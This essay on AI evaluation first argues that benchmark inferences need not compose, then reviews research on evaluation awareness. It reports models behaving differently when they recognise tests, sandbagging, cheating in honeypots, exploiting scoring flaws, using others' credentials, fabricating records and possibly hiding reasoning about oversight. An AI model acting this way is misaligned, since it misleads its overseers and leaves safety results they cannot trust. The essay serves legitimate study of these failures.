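
People often want to get from a benchmark score to a practical decision, such as whether a law firm should use an AI product. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this can go wrong even when every study along the way is sound. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are two inferences, he writes the point as:

Warr(*C*₁) and Warr(*C*₂) do not imply Warr(*C*₂ after *C*₁)

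"Warr" means there is enough evidence for the intended use. The first inference might go from a benchmark score to the quality of a product's drafts, and the second from that quality to the number of errors that reach clients.

Suppose a model answers 90% of a benchmark's legal questions correctly, and lawyers in another study catch 80% of the errors in drafts. Multiplying these rates may not reliably predict how many of the model's errors lawyers would miss. The calculation assumes that 10 out of 100 memos would be wrong and that the lawyers would miss 2 of them.

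But perhaps the benchmark supplied the relevant law with each question, while the product has to search for it and gets 15 memos in 100 wrong. Perhaps the lawyers in the study were checking the work of junior colleagues, and they would catch only 40% of the product's mistakes because those are more fluently written. If both are true, 9 wrong memos in every 100 would reach clients. This could happen even though both studies were correct about what they measured, because neither measured this product's memos.

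Reynolds recommends finding such gaps by writing down what each study was about and comparing the entries. Two inferences can be properly combined only if they concern the same object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence covers the difference. The gaps are easy to overlook when studies use the same words for different things. For example, "the model" may mean a language model in one study and a product with a search engine in the next. The conditions would also differ if a model detected that the benchmark was a test and behaved differently when used for real work.

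Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools looked up documents before answering. When Magesh and colleagues tested such tools, they found hallucinations in their answers to more than 17% of queries.

A benchmark's average score can differ from the accuracy a user gets, even when the product is the same. A product that correctly answers 98% of routine questions and 50% of unusual ones will score 90% on a benchmark in which one question in six is unusual. A firm that handles only unusual questions will get wrong answers half the time, and it could not have known this beforehand if the benchmark's designers published only the average.

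More questions of the same kind would not have helped. Reynolds compares this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. It is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the evidence so far, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Success on a legal benchmark likewise fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering questions when someone supplies the law". Distinguishing between these requires questions that don't supply the law.

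One objection is that Kane had already covered this, since he asks for evidence for every assumption in an argument. Reynolds largely accepts the objection, but says he contributes a procedure for cases in which different organisations do the studies and someone else combines them later. Kane wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and Reynolds adds that one must first check whether the links form a chain. The addition is modest, but it is useful when an AI company publishes the benchmark score and a law firm has to decide what to do with it.

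The firm may not need the chain of inference. It could have lawyers review a sample of the product's memos in the usual way, then ask other lawyers, who had not seen the reviews, to look for remaining errors. The result would apply directly to the firm's decision, as long as later memos were similar and the product did not change. The benchmark could still help the firm choose which products to try.

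## Models that recognise a safety test

Developers test a model's safety by putting it in situations where it could do something harmful or dishonest and counting how often it does. They expect it to behave much the same way when customers use it. That expectation is wrong if the model recognises the test and acts differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

### When measuring changes the target

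A speed camera can be accurate and still give a poor idea of how fast people usually drive. Suppose drivers average 68 miles per hour on a road but slow to 58 where they can see the camera. The camera correctly records 58. A hidden camera might have errors of 15 miles per hour in either direction, but a thousand of its readings would average very close to 68, while a thousand from the visible camera would still average 58.

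Here the test records the model's behaviour correctly but has also changed that behaviour, whereas the forgotten bowl on the kitchen scale made the reading wrong without changing the flour. Social scientists call a measurement reactive when it changes what it measures.

If every driver slowed by 10 on seeing the camera, we could correct the readings by adding 10 to each. But a driver who thinks the camera is there to catch people in the bus lane will leave the bus lane and stay at 68, and one who thinks the police are looking for suspiciously slow cars may speed up. To correct the readings, we would need to know what each driver thinks the camera is for.

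A model's ability to recognise a test can also make a pass much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that safe models pass a certain test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favour of safety. Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises the test in 60% of runs and passes all of those, along with 20% of the remaining runs. Its overall pass rate is then 68%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass drops to 1.4. Adding more tests of the same kind helps less than one might hope, because the cues that reveal one test probably reveal the others.

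A model that recognises a test still gives a valid result if it behaves as it otherwise would, just as a driver who notices the camera and carries on at 68 still gives a true reading. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". It is a goal of the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models, under which a model may mention that it might be in a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real.

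### What a probe for evaluation awareness detects

The most direct way to find out whether models can recognise tests is to ask them. In 2025 researchers gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. On records of agents working with software tools, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.996 for humans. All the models answered "test" too often. However, asking raises the possibility of a test, which might not otherwise have come up.

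Probes avoid this problem because a researcher can read the activations without raising the subject. Probes are usually trained on benchmark questions, which represent tests, and requests to chatbots, which represent real use. Layout is a confound because many benchmark questions include four lettered options, which requests to chatbots rarely do.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated layout from purpose by collecting four groups of prompts and training two probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe was trained on only the first and third groups in the table, and the paired probe on all four.

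| Group | Where the prompts came from | Labelled "test" by the standard probe | Labelled "test" by the paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | Three benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in free form | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests in free form | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
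| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | ShareGPT messages rewritten by another model, DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe did very well in the first and third rows but got almost everything wrong in the other two. A simple detector of benchmark layout would have done about the same. Formal writing does not explain these errors, because when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ordinary requests in academic prose but kept their free form, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests. Devbunova had also matched the lengths of the prompts in the two training groups.

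The paired probe could not succeed by recognising layout, because each layout was used for both tests and ordinary requests. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying concept, but it could instead have learned to recognise the topics ShareGPT users ask about. Every ordinary request, in either layout, originally came from ShareGPT, and none of the tests did, so a probe that recognised those topics would sort all four groups correctly. It would also do well on the held-out prompts, which came from the same collections.

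DeepSeek-V3's rewriting may have introduced a second clue, because the model rewrote ordinary requests but no benchmark questions. Among prompts in the benchmark layout, a probe could therefore distinguish DeepSeek's wording from the exam writers'.

For the free-form tests, Devbunova took only the first line of each MuTual dialogue, and describes this as an approximation. An opening line doesn't test anything on its own, and it is hard to see how a model could tell from it that it was being tested. The paired probe still labelled every one of these lines a test, which is easier to understand if the probe had learned to recognise MuTual.

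Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections that researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as a test. This is strong evidence against the probes as general detectors of tests, but weaker evidence against them as detectors of what the model has recognised, because the model may have processed these prompts as real requests. The labels record whether a prompt came from a test, not whether the model recognised it as one. Probes for truth had the same difficulty with misconceptions.

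Using several collections for each group, then training on some and testing on others, would help settle the matter. DeepSeek-V3 could also rewrite some of the exam questions. If the error rate stayed near 7% under those conditions, the explanation based on sources would be much weaker. Devbunova's main claim is that the usual way of training these probes cannot distinguish awareness of a test from sensitivity to layout. The 94.5% is enough to establish that for this model, whatever the outcome of these checks.

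### Reading the signal and changing it

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and probed 35 of them. They also gave the models Devbunova's four groups of prompts and scored the models' own answers. The best model distinguished tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. The models' answers, like the standard probe, had largely followed the layout.

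The activations usually contained more information than the answers. In one experiment, Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether a text came from testing or deployment. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They infer that rewording disrupts the model's answer but not its internal distinction between testing and deployment. That may be right, but rewording also leaves the subject matter unchanged, so a probe that relied on subject matter would perform just as well.

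To test whether the models used the signal, the researchers added it to the activations, much as Marks and Tegmark had added a truth direction. Adding it at a single layer had very little effect, changing the AUROC for recognising tests by at most 0.017 in three models. This could mean that the signal was detectable but the models did not use it.

A stronger intervention gave a different result. When Nayan and colleagues added the signal at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model became worse at telling tests from real use, and the success rate of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench changed by 7.5 percentage points (15 requests). Adding random directions had no such effect. The success rate rose when they pushed the activations towards "evaluation" and fell when they pushed them towards "deployment", so the model became less safe as its internal state became more like that of a model being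 tested.

The comparison between one layer and three is slightly imperfect because the single-layer trials used different models. The random directions also don't show that the effective direction represents being in a test. It might also encode layout or subject matter, and either could affect how a model responds to a harmful request. Still, the weak effect at one layer did not prove that the signal had no use.

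Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 possible pairs showed a significant correlation, so a developer who reports one measure gives little information about the others. In that pair, models that were better at recognising tests were less easily swayed by the framing of a harmful request, with a correlation of −0.79. The p-value was below 0.001, which would meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 for 15 comparisons. The strength of the probe's signal had almost no correlation with how well a model recognised tests when asked (−0.11).

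### Six models that did worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that come across a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models did worse in a safety test than on comparable decisions in real use. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

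The news site Infobae compares a test of whether agents respect warnings with real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the real cases. The models' written reasoning included a statement that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

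Those last figures also matter outside testing, because a model that sometimes mistakes a real warning for part of an exercise can behave as it would in a test while working for customers.

Hsu and Arnesen trace the gap to what the models thought was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning identified the right objective, respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when it named resistance to prompt injection instead. The overall rate was 46.1%. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page, hoping an agent will follow them. An agent that finds a note saying "do not delete this folder" should normally obey it, but has a reason to ignore it if its reasoning treats the note as a planted instruction.

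These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the conduct. A model that was going to ignore the note anyway might mention prompt injection to justify doing so. The same doubt arose about people who saw a white dress and said it was in shadow, and in both cases an experiment is better evidence. Hsu and Arnesen added information to the test. Saying that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the correct objective raised success substantially and naming an incorrect one lowered it.

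That result fits their explanation, but telling an agent that a test is about respecting warnings comes close to telling it to respect warnings, which would probably help in real use too. So the experiment is good evidence that an agent's interpretation of a warning affects what it does, but weaker evidence that misread tests explain the whole gap.

Some of the gap may have nothing to do with recognising a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model can mistake a test for real use and still act differently in real use, because the test represents the real situation badly. Agents would do worse in the test without suspecting anything if obeying its warnings meant abandoning the whole task, while obeying those in Codex usually meant a small detour. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six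 models is a small sample.

Other experiments make it more plausible that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is measuring. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, which sometimes described a test of the model's ability to follow instructions and sometimes a test of its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, with and without added statements. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests that had no added statement. Adding a statement that the situation was real reduced this to 12.2%, and adding one that a grader would assess the response reduced it to 13.2%. If the models had been responding to whether they were in a test, these two statements should have had opposite effects.

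The estimates depend on the scoring method. Nayan and colleagues found 21 significant effects of such sentences out of 140 when a language model judged the answers, but only one when they searched the same kind of answers for keywords.

Training can also make a model behave worse when it is told it will be graded. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when a prompt said that its work would be graded and the grader was plainly visible. Its training had linked grading with getting a high mark by any means.

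Recognising a test can also make models behave better, which is the more familiar effect. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it. This need not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen. A model whose reasoning correctly identifies a test of honesty has a reason to be honest, while one that mistakes a test of caution for something else may be less cautious. Because the effect can go in either direction, researchers cannot correct safety scores in general by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

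### Comparing models by their test scores

A test with a large gap may still rank models correctly. In a later post on how it measures whether models behave as intended, OpenAI says that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to respect warnings more in real use. It takes this as a sign that the test was still somewhat useful for comparing models.

If every model did 20 points worse in the test than in real use, the test would still rank them correctly. But the actual gaps differed by as much as 27 points. Suppose one model scores 50% in the test with a gap of 10.2 points, and another scores 40% with a gap of 37.4. The test would rank the first model higher, even though it would respect warnings 60.2% of the time in real use and the second would respect them 77.4% of the time. OpenAI's finding suggests that such reversals were not typical among these six models. It gives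 some support for choosing the higher-scoring of two models when their scores are very different, but little when they are similar. A developer can't use it to estimate how often either model will ignore a warning.

### Reports on the newest models

Anthropic has also said that its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. In its 2026 Risk Report, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic is also concerned about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test of dangerous abilities.

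A model may score low because it lacks an ability or because it is deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* comments on OpenAI's safety report on those models. OpenAI had found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Outside evaluators disagreed about whether its biological abilities had improved, and the commentary suggests that sandbagging best explains the weaker results. That suspicion is reasonable, but evaluators who use different tasks often disagree even when a model isn't sandbagging, so the scores do little to confirm it.

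Anthropic gave an investigator tools that read the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2. The investigator reviewed transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10. A 6 is supposed to mean that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. As cheema reports, 43% of the transcripts received at least a 6, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

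cheema complains that Anthropic does not say how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much, and this is the information a reader most needs. If awareness made Mythos 5.2 more careful in those audits, its results are too flattering, and if it had the effect that Hsu and Arnesen found, they are too harsh. It would also help to know how often the same procedure gives a 6 to transcripts from real use. Without that null test, some of the 43% might come from the tools or the judge.

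In November 2026 peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect on behaviour in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment used a honeypot, a test that offers an agent a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

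A drop from 34% to 7% is large, but peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and, because of the cost, covered only one change of wording, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. Effects selected for being striking often shrink when others repeat the experiment. After another researcher commented, peralice also withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model very paranoid.

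The added line told the model that it was being tested and roughly what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare statement about being in an evaluation changes nothing. Both of peralice's figures come from a test, and neither shows how often Fable 5.2 takes shortcuts in real work. On a wider set of honeypots, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also exploited scoring flaws in a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. If it does that often, the low honeypot figure makes it look more honest than it is, though one task is weak evidence.

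### More realistic tests

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the possible remedies. The most obvious is to make tests resemble real use. According to Business Standard, Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure.

Realism may involve more than one property of a test scenario. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested in its scenarios depended on the plausibility of the task, not the realism of the setting. A detailed office simulation will not help much if no employer would assign the task. The study also found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being in a test, so the absence of such comments doesn't show that a scenario is convincing.

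Tests also become less realistic to newer models. OpenAI reports that newer models are better at noticing artificial features, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to identify. A test can therefore give different results for two models partly because only one of them recognised it.

The most direct way to check a safety test is to see whether improvement on it carries over to real use. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had observed and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and other safeguards at the time, so the tests may account for only part of the improvement.

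### Replaying real conversations

A developer can build tests from real conversations instead of imitating them. OpenAI takes users' conversations with its models, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. Because the opening is real, the developer doesn't need to make it look realistic. OpenAI adds that ordinary tests tend to concentrate on failures someone already had in mind, while a sample of real conversations also includes situations nobody thought to test. It also points out that evaluators outside the companies can use the method if they have access to suitable conversations.

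*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* checked the method against what happened after release. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the replays as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. The replays also helped predict how often particular kinds of misconduct would occur. For kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays gave a better estimate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 comparisons, and than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4.

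Those counts are encouraging but small. A fair coin would land heads at least 8 times in 11 tosses about 11% of the time, and 4 times in 4 about 6% of the time. The previous model's rate is also an easy baseline to beat, because using it amounts to predicting no change, and these comparisons include only cases with a large change.

Replaying is harder for agents because a new model may run a command that the old one never ran, so there is no recorded result to give it. OpenAI has another language model invent the result, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded results of other commands. An invented result can contradict something the agent has already seen, which brings back the artificiality that the method was meant to avoid. The recorded conversations also show what people asked an older model to do, and they may ask a more capable one to do other things.

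Replays can also miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous in 1 out of 100,000 conversations, a replay of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no example. OpenAI therefore also uses auditing agents, which repeatedly vary the tasks in search of misconduct. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use, because the auditor deliberately looks for misconduct.

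### Suppressing the internal signal

The third remedy changes the model's activations during the test instead of changing the test. If researchers can find a direction in the activations that represents being in a test, they can subtract it and see how the model acts without it. Devbunova cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then suppressed that behaviour by removing such a direction. Because they had trained the behaviour into the model, they knew what they were trying to remove, whereas researchers testing an ordinary model have no such known behaviour to check against.

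Devbunova's experiment shows how subtracting the direction can go wrong. If the direction mainly represents benchmark layout, subtracting it may weaken the model's internal representation of a question's multiple-choice format but leave any recognition of the test in place. The intervention might also change something else that affects safety. Nayan and colleagues both raised and lowered the rate of harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B, and a researcher who saw only the new rate would not know whether it was closer to the rate in real use.

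A model can act on the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it, so a drop in mentions of testing doesn't show that the model has stopped making the distinction. Nayan and colleagues cite a study in which the model QwQ-32B expressed awareness of a test in 17.8% of cases, 58.0% after researchers strengthened the corresponding signal and 0.8% after they weakened it. An OpenAI study of its o3 model found a similar ambiguity after ordinary safety training. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons or to leave its reasoning about oversight unstated. OpenAI says it is still working on how to tell these apart, and warns that training directly against such reasoning could make the reasoning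 harder to detect.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also objects that suppression treats evaluation awareness as a single quantity to reduce, although a model behaves quite differently when it believes a request is testing its abilities than when it believes the request is testing its boundaries. Suppressing both beliefs at once could raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common in that test.

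Comparison with real use can still show whether suppressing the signal has helped. Suppose a model respects warnings in 45% of test cases, and in 60% after researchers subtract the signal. If it respects 65% of comparable warnings in real use, the subtraction has removed most of the gap. If it respects only 40%, the subtraction has made the test more misleading. Researchers would have to compare several kinds of warning, because a subtraction that raised every score would appear to work wherever the original scores were too low. They would also need to repeat the comparison for the next model, which may react to the test differently.
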